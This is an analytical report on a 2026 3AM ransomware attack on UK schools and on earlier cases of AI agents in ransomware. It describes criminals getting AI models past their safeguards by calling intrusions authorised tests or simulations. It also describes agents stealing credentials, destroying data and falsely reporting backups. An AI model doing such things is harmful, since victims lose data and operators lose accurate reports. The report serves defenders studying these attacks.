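# The 3AM ransomware attack on a UK school estate and the evidence that AI took part (September to December 2026)

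## The 3AM group, school networks and AI agents

Between 10 and 19 September 2026, a criminal using the 3AM ransomware broke into the network of a UK "school estate", the security company Bitdefender's term for a group of connected school networks. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, often with a threat to publish stolen data. The attacker copied financial files, connected three previously separate parts of the estate, and encrypted 37 machines. The case drew attention because Bitdefender's report of 3 November 2026, *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026), described a "hybrid" attack, in which a person did some of the hands-on work and a language model seemed to do the rest. The press covered the report the next day. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) described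 a person who chose the objectives and an AI agent that carried out the repetitive steps and retried the ones that failed. Bitdefender claims only that this is the first such case it has investigated or, in the wording quoted in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), the first it has documented in Europe. Bitdefender, which sells security products, is the only first-hand source.

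### How a ransomware attack runs

Encryption comes at the end of a ransomware attack, often after days of less visible activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group, drawing mainly on incidents that its Mandiant division investigated, describes attackers who deployed ransomware only after breaking into a network and who in most cases also stole data.

An attacker can first get in with a stolen password, through an internet-facing device that nobody has patched, or by deceiving an employee over the phone. From the first machine, the attacker finds out which computers exist, who uses them and which accounts have power over others. Passwords stored on that machine give access to a second one, and passwords stored there give access to more, until the attacker controls an administrator's account. The DFIR Report, a publication that reconstructs intrusions in detail, describes one that followed this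 pattern. The intruder mapped the network with standard Windows tools and created new accounts with very high administrative rights. On the second and third days, the intruder reached the server that holds the organisation's accounts and then the backup server, copied the account database and decrypted the passwords saved in the backup software.

Attackers target backup servers because they store passwords for the machines they copy, and because a victim who can restore everything has little reason to pay. Stolen data lets attackers put pressure even on a victim with good backups. In the note it left on encrypted machines in 2023, 3AM told victims that their backups had disappeared, and that it would sell their financial documents and their employees' personal details if they refused a deal.

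The person who breaks into a network may not have written the ransomware. Under ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the encrypting program and other criminals, called affiliates, use it for a share of the ransom. The core group usually also runs the site where victims negotiate and the leak site where it names those who have not paid. The Gentlemen, a larger group than 3AM, currently works this way. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen*, its operators advertise on underground forums and invite penetration testers, who know how to break into networks, to join as affiliates. Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026) says affiliates get encryptors for Windows, Linux, network storage and the servers that host virtual machines. The group's administrator also seems to carry out some of the attacks.

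Affiliates also switch ransomware suppliers. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* tracked one affiliate through LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen, partly by using licence identifiers in the attacker's copies of a commercial intrusion tool. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) distinguishes expensive intrusions aimed at large enterprises from high-volume ransomware-as-a-service attacks on mid-sized organisations. The high-volume attacks cost little and bring lower demands, but a higher-than-average share of victims pay.

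Calling an incident "a 3AM attack" therefore identifies the encryptor but reveals little about who carried it out. If a language model took part in the school attack, the affiliate probably brought it. Bitdefender's evidence concerns the hands-on work inside the network, and none of it indicates that the 3AM program itself contains AI.

### 3AM from 2023 to 2026

Symantec, another security company, published the first description of 3AM on 13 September 2023. Symantec's *3AM* covers a single attack, in which an affiliate tried to install LockBit, a better-known ransomware program, and switched to 3AM when LockBit was blocked. The attackers got 3AM onto only three machines, and security software stopped it on two. The program appeared to be entirely new and is written in Rust, a programming language that several ransomware groups had recently taken up. Its name comes from the ending it adds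 to encrypted files, ".threeamtime", and from the ransom note, which opens by calling 3 am "the time of mysticism".

Coker dates the encryptor to February 2023, seven months before Symantec's description. That date probably comes from the news site BleepingComputer, which knew of a 3AM attack that month, according to Vumetric's *Hackers use new 3AM ransomware to save failed LockBit attack* (2023). The group's own postings point to a later start. Ransomware.live's *Threeam/3am*, which tracks names posted on ransomware leak sites, dates the earliest attack on a listed victim to 4 August 2023. Both dates can be right if the group was active for some months before it opened a leak site, but the February date relies on a single outlet's knowledge of an attack.

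3AM's early victims were mostly small companies. *ThreeAM ransomware* (2023), a study that the French security company Intrinsec posted on its website in January 2024, counted about a dozen attacks between 13 September and 26 October 2023, mostly on companies in the United States. Ten of the victims had at most 50 employees and revenue below $5 million. Intrinsec attributes this to small firms often lacking the money and staff to protect their systems. It also found signs that the group was testing a new way to pressure victims, possibly with automated accounts on X that told a victim's followers about the theft.

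The most detailed public account of a 3AM attack before the school case is *A familiar playbook with a twist*, published by the security company Sophos in May 2025. It describes an attack from earlier that year. The attackers studied the organisation, then signed an employee up to mailing lists so that 24 unwanted emails arrived within three minutes. They phoned the employee from what looked like the IT department's own number, and the employee let them take control of the computer through a remote-help program that comes with Windows. They installed a backdoor inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose contents the organisation's security software could not inspect. 3AM did not invent the trick with the emails and the call, which Microsoft had described in May 2024 and Sophos had seen attempted more than 55 times.

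The attackers were running commands on a server five hours after they got in. They later obtained an administrator account for the whole network, though Sophos found no trace of how, and moved to nine more machines. A second login check stopped them from opening remote desktop sessions, and they failed to remove either that check or the security software. On the third day they copied about 868 GB of data to a commercial cloud store. On the ninth day they found the one server without security software and used it to try to encrypt 88 other computers over the network. Sophos says its product blocked most of this and the damage stayed largely on that one server. The school attack was broadly similar, with nine days inside the network, stolen administrator credentials and an unmanaged machine that the attacker used to reach the others. Sophos mentions no AI, so a 3AM affiliate could get that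 far without it.

Who runs 3AM is less certain than later summaries suggest. Symantec could not say whether the ransomware's developers had links to a known group, though it noticed that some of the program's settings resembled those of Conti, a large Russian-speaking ransomware group that split into smaller ones in 2022. Intrinsec found the leak site's page at an ordinary internet address, outside Tor, the anonymising network that normally hides such sites. The server gave an unusual response, as did 27 others, almost all of them at one hosting company. Six of these others resembled servers that another firm had tied to the BlackCat ransomware group. From such overlaps, and from shared methods, Intrinsec judged it "likely" that 3AM operates under Royal, which grew out of one of Conti's teams. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since unrelated criminals can rent from the same host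 and buy access from the same brokers.

Others repeated the judgement with more confidence. Sophos credited Intrinsec and others with the view that 3AM is a rebranding of Royal, which later took the name BlackSuit. That is more than Intrinsec had written. Red Piranha's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) then presented the analysis of the 2025 attack as independent work that had reached the same conclusion. Sophos did have clues of its own. Leaked chat logs of the Black Basta group mention 3AM, the backdoor contacted an internet address known from a BlackSuit case, and the attackers gave one scheduled task a name from a Conti manual. But that manual had leaked in 2021, so anyone could have copied from it by 2025. Blackpoint Cyber's *Threat Profile* (2025) seems right that it is not known whether 3AM is an old group under a new name or the work of people who left one.

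Ransomware.live recorded no new 3AM victims between 25 May 2025 and 1 May 2026, though the group was active for some of that time. Nine names appeared on 1 May, including a company whose attack the tracker dates to November 2025. Twelve more followed on 12 June. RansomLook's *3am*, a second tracker, shows three posts in August. By 23 November, Ransomware.live listed 100 victims in total, the latest dated 9 October. On average 86 days pass between an attack and its listing, and victims who pay may never appear, so the leak site is a poor guide to the group's activity in any given month.

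Three of the 100 victims are in education, including a Catholic school listed in September 2024 and a US school district listed in January 2025. That is far fewer than in manufacturing and professional services, with 20 victims each, or health care, with 18.

### Domains, administrators and trusts

Microsoft's Active Directory lets a school with several hundred computers manage its user accounts and machines together in one directory, called a domain, instead of keeping a separate list of users on each computer. When a teacher types a password on any machine in the domain, a central server called the domain controller checks it. Anyone who controls a domain administrator account can reset other people's passwords, install software across the school and create more administrators. Ransomware affiliates want such an account because it lets them put the encryptor on almost every machine at once.

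Two imaginary schools, Northgate and Southgate, each have their own domain, and one IT team of three looks after both. At first the two directories are not connected, so a Northgate teacher visiting Southgate has no account there and cannot log on. Similarly, an intruder who steals Northgate's administrator password controls Northgate's domain but still needs a separate way into Southgate's.

To avoid keeping two accounts for everybody, the team then sets up a domain trust, a configured link that lets accounts from one domain log on in another. (Domain trusts are unrelated to the academy trusts that run many schools in England.) Southgate's machines now accept Northgate's confirmation of a user's identity, and if the trust is two-way, Northgate's machines accept Southgate's as well. The trust only confirms identity, and the team still decides what rights a Northgate user has at Southgate.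 A team of three will be tempted to give its own Northgate accounts administrator rights in both schools. An attacker who stole the password to one of those accounts would then have the same rights in both.

In the 2026 case the attacker built such links rather than using existing ones. That normally takes administrator rights on both sides, so an intruder who links Northgate to Southgate has probably already obtained passwords for both, perhaps because the shared team kept them in one place. The link is still useful because the intruder can then give an account created at Northgate rights at Southgate, and that access can continue after Southgate's staff notice the theft and change their own passwords.

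Baciu explains that to build a trust between two domains, the administrator has to configure it correctly on both sides, each domain has to be able to find the other by name, and one wrong detail makes the setup fail. Someone doing it for the first time is likely to see several error messages.

### Built-in tools and the agentic loop

The attacker built the trusts with ordinary Windows tools. Security researchers use the term "living off the land" for attacks that use tools already installed on the victim's machines instead of custom malware. Northgate's IT team uses the same tools every week to change settings on distant computers, so security software cannot simply block them and has to use the circumstances to distinguish legitimate uses from attacks. Baciu notes that 84% of the high-severity attacks in Bitdefender's earlier analysis of about 700,000 security incidents involved tools of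 this kind.

The school attacker did not rely only on built-in tools. Baciu writes that everything except the encryptor was a legitimate built-in tool, and Woollacott and Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, repeat this. Yet Baciu also lists several public tools that the attacker brought in, including Mimikatz, which extracts stored passwords. Still, nothing in the toolkit was new. This matters for the question of AI because a general-purpose language model can write commands for Windows' own tools without special preparation. Such models learn from public manuals and forums, which cover those tools in great detail.

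An agentic loop is a program that sends each result to a language model, runs the command the model returns, and repeats. People usually call the program and the model together an AI agent. Suppose an intruder uses such a program to link Northgate to Southgate. The model returns a first command, and the program runs it on a Northgate server, which returns an error because it cannot find Southgate's domain. The program sends the error to the model. The model returns a command to check how the server looks up names, and the output shows a missing entry. The model's next command adds the entry, and the program tries the link again. The loop can run unattended until the link works or it reaches a limit its owner has set.

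With a fixed script, the author writes every command in advance and can include a remedy for the naming problem only if they foresaw it. Otherwise, the script stops or continues through later steps that cannot succeed, and a second run will fail in the same place unless something on the network changes. A loop can respond to an error that nobody planned for. Scripts are fast, inexpensive and decades older than language models, so speed or repetition alone does not show that a model took part.

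A person who asks a chatbot for help can do that too, possibly with the same model, but has to copy the error into a chat window, read the answer, decide whether it makes sense and run the new command on the server. Each round takes time and gives the person a chance to reject the advice or change the plan. Trend Micro describes the difference as AI acting as the operator rather than the assistant.

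That contrast is much harder to see from inside a victim's network, where logs can show which commands ran and when, but not who composed them. Bitdefender had no access to the machine the attacker worked from, so Baciu cannot identify the model or say where it ran, and does not rule out that someone pasted text back and forth by hand between the model and the school's network. The company has three categories for attacks that involve AI, and called this one a hybrid because it fitted none of them cleanly. In the Northgate example, a hybrid attack would mean that a person decides to link the two schools, leaves the model to deal with the errors and takes over again once the link works. An investigator with only the logs would have to infer this division of work from the timing of the commands and from how much each new attempt differs from the one that failed.

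## AI agents in ransomware attacks before the school case

In several earlier attacks, investigators could read what the attacker had typed to the AI instead of inferring it from a victim's logs. In one early account, from August 2025, the AI company Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. Claude Code works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and turns requests in ordinary language into code that it can run. The criminal used it to carry out steps of the attack on the victims' own networks, a practice Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, puts the number of targets at 17 or more and describes the AI as both a support tool and an active operator.

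Anthropic could tell that AI took part because requests to its model, Claude, pass through its systems. Outsiders cannot check those records, though the company had no obvious reason to invent misuse of its own product. The case involved data theft and extortion. The next case also involved encryption, and there was much less sign of a person at work.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security software company, reported what it considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives the attacker its name and follows it across two servers.

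The first server ran Langflow, a free program for building applications on language models. Older versions have a known flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server over the internet run code on it without logging in. Clark thinks such servers attract attackers because people often set them up in a hurry and leave valuable keys on them. The agent first looked for keys to AI services and cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network for other services and tried default passwords on them. One password opened a file store, and the agent listed its contents and fetched files whose names suggested they held credentials. It also left a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

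The real target was a second server, which was part of a company's live systems and open to the internet. It ran a database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores settings for large applications. The agent logged in to the database with its most powerful account. It then attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using a weakness from 2021 and a default signing key that has been public since 2020. Clark acknowledges that none of these techniques was new.

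The best-known detail of the case comes from one of the attempts on Nacos. The agent added its own administrator account to the database and tried to log in with it 12 seconds later, but the login failed. After another 12 seconds, the agent tested a default login and, in the same step, prepared a new password in the scrambled form Nacos stores. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account, scrambled the password by a different method and created the account again. The new login worked 11 seconds later.

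Next the agent spent about eight minutes testing whether it could get out of the database and into the machine running it. It seems to have found no way, removed its test files and left a marker recording the cleanup. Then it encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Finally it deleted entire databases.

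The victim probably could not have recovered the data by paying. The agent's code generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so Clark concludes that the encrypted settings are lost for good. However, the agent was evidently receiving the output of its other commands, so the key could have survived in its session records, which Sysdig could not see. There is no sign that anyone planned to keep it. According to a comment in the code, the deleted databases had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of such a copy.

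### How Sysdig recognised a language model

Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, pieces of code the attacker sent to run on the victims' machines. Many contained comments in plain English explaining what the code was for and why the attacker had picked a particular database, including which ones seemed likely to bring the best return. Clark argues that language models annotate even throwaway code by default, which people do not do.

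The remarks are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have copied it from a chatbot and run it. The timing makes that less likely, because a person passing errors to a chatbot by hand would have struggled to respond within 12 or 19 seconds and to keep this up over hundreds of payloads. A fixed script would have been fast enough, but the corrections were too specific for one. Clark gives other examples of such corrections. When the file store replied in a different format from the one the agent had asked for, the next payload read the new format. When the database blocked a deletion because other data depended on it, the next payload lifted that restriction, repeated the deletion and put the restriction back.

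Clark reads these corrections as accurate diagnoses, but the evidence for the login is a little weaker. The new code changed the scrambling method and also used a simpler password, so its success does not show which change mattered, and Clark's explanation of the original fault is a reconstruction. The corrections were still so fast and varied that a model is far more likely than a script to have made them.

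Clark's third argument is that the agent responded to text planted on the target in a way that makes sense only if something had read and understood it. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. Clark does not disclose the text or the response, presumably to keep the trick working, so other researchers cannot judge how strong the argument is. The planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, as does a remark that the agent saved one stolen file "inside the jail". A decoy would explain how Sysdig got the full text of the payloads, which the victim of an ordinary attack would rarely have.

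The last argument concerns the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation that a model could have reproduced from its training data. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark leaves two explanations open. The model may have made up the payment details, which would mean that any ransom would have gone to a stranger and that nobody checked the note before the agent left it. Or the operator may have given the agent an address that happens to match the example, which would mean that a person had prepared the extortion in advance. The address is therefore poor evidence of autonomy until someone establishes who controls the wallet.

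### The person behind JADEPUFFER

Clark's report describes an extortion operation that a model drove "end-to-end", but it also gives reasons to think a person may have been involved. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or settings, and it never saw the agent find the password for the target's database. The agent already had the password when it arrived, and Clark describes its origin as unknown. An earlier automated search could have found it, but a person could equally have bought or stolen it and pointed the agent at that server.

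Sysdig later described the human role more explicitly. In July, Clark used JADEPUFFER as the name of the operator, meaning an attacker whose abilities come from an AI agent. In a follow-up, Sysdig wrote of "the operator behind JADEPUFFER", who had moved on to ransomware that destroys trained AI models. Such models can cost more than $500,000 to build, and a victim without a backup cannot simply restore one. One would expect this change of target from someone running a criminal business and adjusting its methods.

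The claim of full autonomy is therefore too broad, although "autonomous" fairly describes the hands-on work between the break-in and the ransom note. Sysdig found no sign that anyone intervened during that stage, and the lost key and doubtful payment address suggest that nobody was supervising closely. But someone had to set up the agent, give it a goal and pay for the model or steal access to one. That person may also have chosen the victim and supplied the password.

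In July 2026 another security company, Northwave, described attackers' scripts that looked AI-generated. Appearance alone is much weaker evidence than Sysdig had. The attackers could have got such scripts from a chatbot days before the attack, or from another criminal who had used one, and an investigator can't tell from their style who ran them or who decided what to do next. At most, the scripts suggest that AI helped the attackers. To show that AI ran the attack, an investigator would also need something like the sequence of errors and corrections in JADEPUFFER.

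### Aurora and the Cursor agent

In August 2026 researchers got a much better view because Aurora (also written Aur0ra), a ransomware group that became active in April 2026, had mistakenly left a server open to the internet. The security companies Gambit Security and CloudSEK published their analyses on 27 August. CloudSEK (2026) describes the find as an operator's entire home directory, which anyone could read without a password. It contained stolen credentials sorted by victim, a history of typed commands, the Aurora encryptor and chat logs from Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. Like Claude Code, Cursor has an agent that can edit code and run commands by itself.

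Gambit reviewed 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the agent, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). The hackers got the agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by telling it that the attack was a simulation. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model through Cursor against 10 victims between 8 April and 26 May. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives 21 May as the last day and calls the ten organisations targets. The word "targets" fits better with Reuters' count of at least seven companies broken into, including a Belgian chemical company.

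In each case the hackers gave the agent its access to the victim's network, through either a working login or an existing connection. Sometimes they stated what they wanted to know, such as which rights a certain user had, and left the method to the agent. At other times they named the tool it should use or told it to follow an attack plan from an earlier session. The agent's tasks included mapping the domain, scanning for other machines and trying to get into more powerful accounts.

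Most commands failed at first. According to the Gambit researchers whom Coker quotes, the agent then revised its commands and scripts several times for each task. Some tasks eventually succeeded, while others ended with only a report of what the agent had tried. The conversation that produced these retries survived, so it provides a record of what an agent's retries look like. Bitdefender had no such conversation for the school estate.

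CloudSEK's description of the same operator gives AI a smaller role. CloudSEK counted more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026. At 17 of them, the operator gained domain-level control or could work on a machine interactively. CloudSEK lists Cursor under planning, because the operator used it in the final weeks to draft and reason through attacks, including a complete plan in Russian for abusing the system that issues a domain's digital certificates. But the enumeration followed the same sequence with the same file names every time, which looks more like a personal routine than the work of a model.

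Gambit's and CloudSEK's accounts probably differ partly in emphasis. The two companies seem to have worked from the same directory, and an agent that writes a plan in one session can carry it out in the next. If Gambit's ten organisations are among CloudSEK's twenty or more, the operator attacked roughly half of the victims without the agent, or at least without leaving a chat behind. In that case, AI was an addition to a method that already worked.

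Sophos examined the group separately and published its findings at the start of November, a day before Bitdefender's report on the school estate. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that Sophos recovered traces of Cursor in late August. The traces showed that the attackers gave agents logins, targets and objectives. The agents mapped the networks, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks they gained the ability to manage the domain. Three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

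People controlled the break-in and the decision to deploy the ransomware. They also gave the agent specific instructions. One operator told it to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and find a quieter method, and another message asked it to locate the backup servers. The attackers described their intrusions as authorised tests to get past the models' safeguards. They relied almost entirely on Anthropic's models at first and later added others from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor itself. Sophos thinks the change may have come when the group moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions.

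Sophos has high confidence that, as part of that tool-building, the group used AI to test whether its tools could get past endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on each machine and can block it. Sophos is equally confident that the group then gave associates similar technology for Aurora attacks. A victim would not see this use of AI, because the tests took place before the attack and the victim would encounter only the finished tool.

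Attackers who used AI agents could still break in by entirely traditional means. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) mentions an Aurora case that began with the same flood of emails and fake help-desk call that a 3AM affiliate had used in 2025. An agent that can search a network for passwords can't replace a persuasive caller, and nothing published about Aurora suggests that the group tried to replace callers with one.

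### Affiliates who approved each step

SOCRadar made another large disclosure on 20 October 2026, two weeks before Bitdefender's report. Its *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" run by affiliates of those two ransomware groups. As with Aurora, the evidence came from the attackers' own machines. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers containing AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 encryptor builds.

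The affiliates used a framework called Phantom. An AI agent carried out the intrusions, but a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Phantom was therefore not autonomous, although the affiliates described it that way. SOCRadar calls this arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". The agent ran in OpenCode, a coding tool comparable to Cursor, and used commercial models through a service called OpenRouter. When a model refused a request, the operator usually reworded it as an authorised security test and tried again with the same model.

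One exposed directory held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. The operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations, but the number it broke into may be lower, and the number whose networks it encrypted lower still. Operator records show that the affiliates got in through several known flaws in internet-facing products. They had only prepared to exploit at least one other flaw, and SOCRadar could not confirm any break-in through it.

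Once inside a network, the affiliates usually mapped the domain, tried to gain administrator rights over it, collected passwords, and copied files from executives and the finance, human resources and legal departments. They used AI-managed notes to track victims, stolen credentials and progress. But according to SOCRadar, reused passwords helped them most. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the software that managed security. The affiliates also tried to impair security products, and their own logs record mixed results against the EDR software that large organisations use.

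It is hard to know how much difference the human approval made. A skilled intruder who reads each proposed command can prevent mistakes like the lost key in JADEPUFFER, but someone who just presses "yes" several dozen times in a session is hardly directing the attack. The number of messages does not distinguish between these cases, because it does not reveal how long anyone spent reading them. The logs do show that these affiliates chose to have a person approve commands, although JADEPUFFER had demonstrated months earlier that an agent could work without one.

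The least supervised of the ransomware attacks was disclosed in July and the most closely supervised in October, so the cases do not show a steady increase in autonomy. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign outside ransomware in which a criminal used three AI agent programs to attack online shops and left the programs almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September alone, they started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. In one case the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. A plausible reason for the difference in supervision is that a card thief with hundreds of targets loses little from a mistake, while an affiliate who has spent days inside one large network could lose the whole ransom. The sources contain no test of this explanation.

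People and AI agents shared the work in both the Aurora and the October cases, so Bitdefender's claim to a first can hold only as the company limits it, to cases it has investigated itself.

### Records from attackers and traces on victims' networks

The source of the evidence affects whether investigators can identify a human decision. The chat log shows that the Aurora operator saw what the agent was doing and told it to stop and try something quieter. From inside the victim's network, the same moment would look like a run of failed logins followed by a different technique, a change that could have been made by a model acting alone or a person working without AI.

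Investigators can answer most of the questions about AI directly from records on the attacker's side. These records contain the instructions, the replies and often the name of the model, and they show where a person set a goal, corrected the agent or took over. Anthropic's records of its own service are similar, but only Anthropic can examine them. There is also outside confirmation for Aurora. The ransom note inside the encryptor matched the group's published note exactly, and CloudSEK found that four of the victims in the directory later appeared on the leak site.

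These records can be wrong or incomplete. An agent may report a success that did not happen, as the JADEPUFFER comment about backed-up databases shows. Sela therefore distinguishes the claims made by the retail attacker's agents from the stolen data on the attacker's server and the compromised websites that others could observe. Chat logs also omit what people did outside the chat, such as phoning an employee or typing a command without the agent. Researchers see such logs mainly when criminals leave a server open, so careful groups may use AI differently, or more, without being observed.

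In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig had the attacker's code, including its comments, and could time each correction to the second. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the code and that a program ran it without waiting for a person. But Sysdig could not see the instructions behind it, so the human operator's role was uncertain and partly remains so. Northwave's scripts support a narrower inference because they provide evidence about who wrote the code but almost none about who used it.

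The traces in the school case also came from the victim's network, so Baciu's conclusion that a language model took part is an inference. The earlier cases make it more believable, because by September 2026 ransomware affiliates had been using agents for this kind of work for months, with commercial tools that anyone could buy. But the Aurora directory suggests that the same operator attacked some victims with an agent and others without, so even proof that a 3AM affiliate owned such a tool would not show that the affiliate used it on the school estate.

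## The attack of 10 to 19 September 2026

Bitdefender could not determine how the attacker got into the school estate. Coker's article, which has the fullest account of the later steps, dates the first activity Bitdefender found to 10 September. By then the attacker was already taking passwords from the estate's backup system, so the break-in came earlier, perhaps by an hour or by weeks. The attacker therefore spent at least nine days inside the network.

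Affiliates can buy access to networks that other criminals have already entered. The 3AM attack that Sophos investigated in 2025 began with a call from someone posing as the IT department, but that is not evidence of how this one began. Because how the attackers got in is unknown, the estate could change every password and still not know whether it had closed the original way in. For the same reason, nobody can say whether AI had any part in the break-in.

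### 10 September: passwords from the backup system

The attacker wanted passwords that would work on other machines, and the estate's backup program, Veeam, was a likely source of them. A backup program has to log in to the machines it copies, so it must store their passwords in a form it can recover, whereas a domain controller only has to check the passwords users type and can store them in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse.

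Windows can encrypt such secrets through its Data Protection API. The key is tied to a particular user or machine, so a thief who copies the file to another computer cannot read it. The API gives much less protection against an intruder who controls the original machine, since Windows will decrypt the secret for a program that runs there with the right permissions. Coker reports that the attacker decrypted the stored credentials through the same API, and so did not have to break the encryption. Baciu lists a published Veeam script among the public tools the attacker brought in. If the attacker used it for this step, they did not have to work out for themselves where Veeam keeps its passwords.

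The credential theft would have been easy for the school's staff to miss, because it does not stop the backups from running and its traces are on the backup server itself. An unfamiliar program there read the stored credentials and used Windows to decrypt them, so the attacker must already have had extensive rights on that server.

Coker's chronology has nothing for 11 September. The attacker may have paused, or may have worked somewhere that left no record.

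### 12 and 13 September: commands to other machines

Over the following weekend the attacker tried to find out which other machines they could reach and whether stolen administrator credentials would work on them. Coker does not say where these credentials came from, but the backup system is the obvious source.

The connection tests came from a machine on which SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, had started the attacker's process. Windows records which program starts each process, and a database program rarely needs to open a command line, so this is one of the more conspicuous traces in the case. It suggests that the attacker was issuing commands through the database instead of logging on to the machine in the usual way. Backup programs often keep their records in such a database, so this may have been the same server as on 10 September, but Coker does not identify it.

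From there the attacker sent a series of commands to Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a part of Windows that lets administrators query and control remote machines. A school technician might use it to check the free disk space on every computer in a building. An intruder with an administrator's password can use it to run commands on those machines and get the results back. Baciu also mentions a public remote-execution tool in the style of Impacket, a well-known collection of programs for communicating with Windows machines over a network.

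This route can also avoid a second login check on remote desktop sessions. In the 2025 case, Sophos found that such a check did not cover commands sent through WMI, which the attackers continued to use. None of the accounts of the school attack mentions a second login check, so the comparison shows only that having one on remote desktop alone might not have helped.

On 13 September some commands failed, and the attacker had to revise one task repeatedly. Bitdefender cites the short intervals between those attempts as part of its evidence that the attacker used a language model. Each attempt with valid credentials would also have left a record on the target of an administrator's account logging in over the network from a machine that administrators do not normally use. Because it was a weekend and few staff were on duty, there would have been little legitimate activity to hide these logins,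 and probably nobody was watching.

### 14 September: two backdoor administrators

Until Monday 14 September, the attacker seems to have relied on other people's accounts, so even a routine password change could have shut the attacker out. The attacker spent part of that Monday making the access last.

One step was to run Mimikatz to extract more passwords. These were useful even to someone who already had administrator credentials, because different accounts control different machines, and an attacker who wants to control several domains needs an administrator account in each.

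The attacker also created two domain administrator accounts, by separate routes according to Coker. Making two was probably a precaution in case the school's staff found and deleted one. A search for accounts made in the same way might then have missed the other. Coker does not explain the two routes or say whether both accounts belonged to the same domain. Ladner mentions only one rogue administrator, and Coker likewise describes a single backdoor account gaining access across the estate on 19 September. Perhaps the attacker used one account for the work and kept the other in reserve.

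These accounts should have been easier to spot than any earlier trace of the attack. A domain controller can record when an account is created and added to the administrators' group, and a school rarely needs new domain administrators. The attacker could still use a backdoor account five days later, so either nobody noticed it or nobody acted in time.

### The theft of about 40 finance files

The attacker then copied about 40 finance-related files and sent them out of the network. No exact date is available for the theft, but Coker describes it after the events of 14 September and before those of 19 September, which suggests that it happened between those dates. Ladner's summary gives a different order, in which the attackers moved through the domains with the rogue account, took data, tried to neutralise the security software and then encrypted the machines. If that order is exact, the theft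 may have happened on 19 September.

The difference affects whose files were stolen. If the theft happened before the domains were linked, the files most likely came from the part of the estate that the attacker entered first, but if it happened later, they could have come from any of the schools. Coker's sequence is the better guide because it follows the attack date by date, whereas Ladner covers the whole attack in a few sentences. But Coker does not date the theft, so the safest statement is that it happened between 14 and 19 September.

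The attacker gathered the files with a copying tool that comes with Windows and sent them to a command-and-control server, the outside computer from which an intruder directs machines inside a network. The files went out as ordinary web requests, like those a browser makes when someone submits a form. Most networks allow such traffic, so an observer would have had to notice the unfamiliar destination to spot the transfer.

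Another trace involves the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. Bitdefender's researchers, whom Coker quotes when describing the theft, call the use of the registry as a "transport" channel unusual and a strong sign for defenders to look for. This seems to mean that the attacker left data among a machine's settings for another program or machine to collect. It is not clear from the quotation whether this data was the stolen files, the output of commands or both.

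Forty files would normally total far less than one gigabyte, compared with about 868 gigabytes taken in the 2025 case. A transfer that small would be hard to notice in a network's daily traffic. The small number also suggests that somebody or something picked out the finance files from everything else on the estate's servers. Financial records can help an extortionist judge how much a victim could pay. It is unclear from the description "finance-related" whether the files also contained personal details, such as salaries or the bank accounts of staff and parents.

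### 19 September: three domains joined

The attacker connected the estate's domains on Saturday 19 September. Within about three hours, according to Coker, the attacker had joined three separate Active Directory domains with two-way trusts and spread the backdoor account's access across them. Baciu says the aim was to reach other schools.

Linking every pair of three domains takes three trusts, each of which must be set up correctly at both ends. Linking two of the domains to a central one would take only two trusts. Either way, the attacker needed administrator rights in all three domains and may have got them from the backup system. After the attack, Bitdefender recommended never keeping privileged credentials for several domains in one place, possibly because this estate had done so.

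The attacker already controlled three domains and could have encrypted each in turn using separate administrator accounts. Connecting the domains with trusts allowed the attacker to work with one account from one machine. If that was a backdoor account in one domain, one-way trusts would have been enough. Two-way trusts also let accounts from the other domains log on in that domain. The attacker may have chosen them for flexibility or because they are a common choice.

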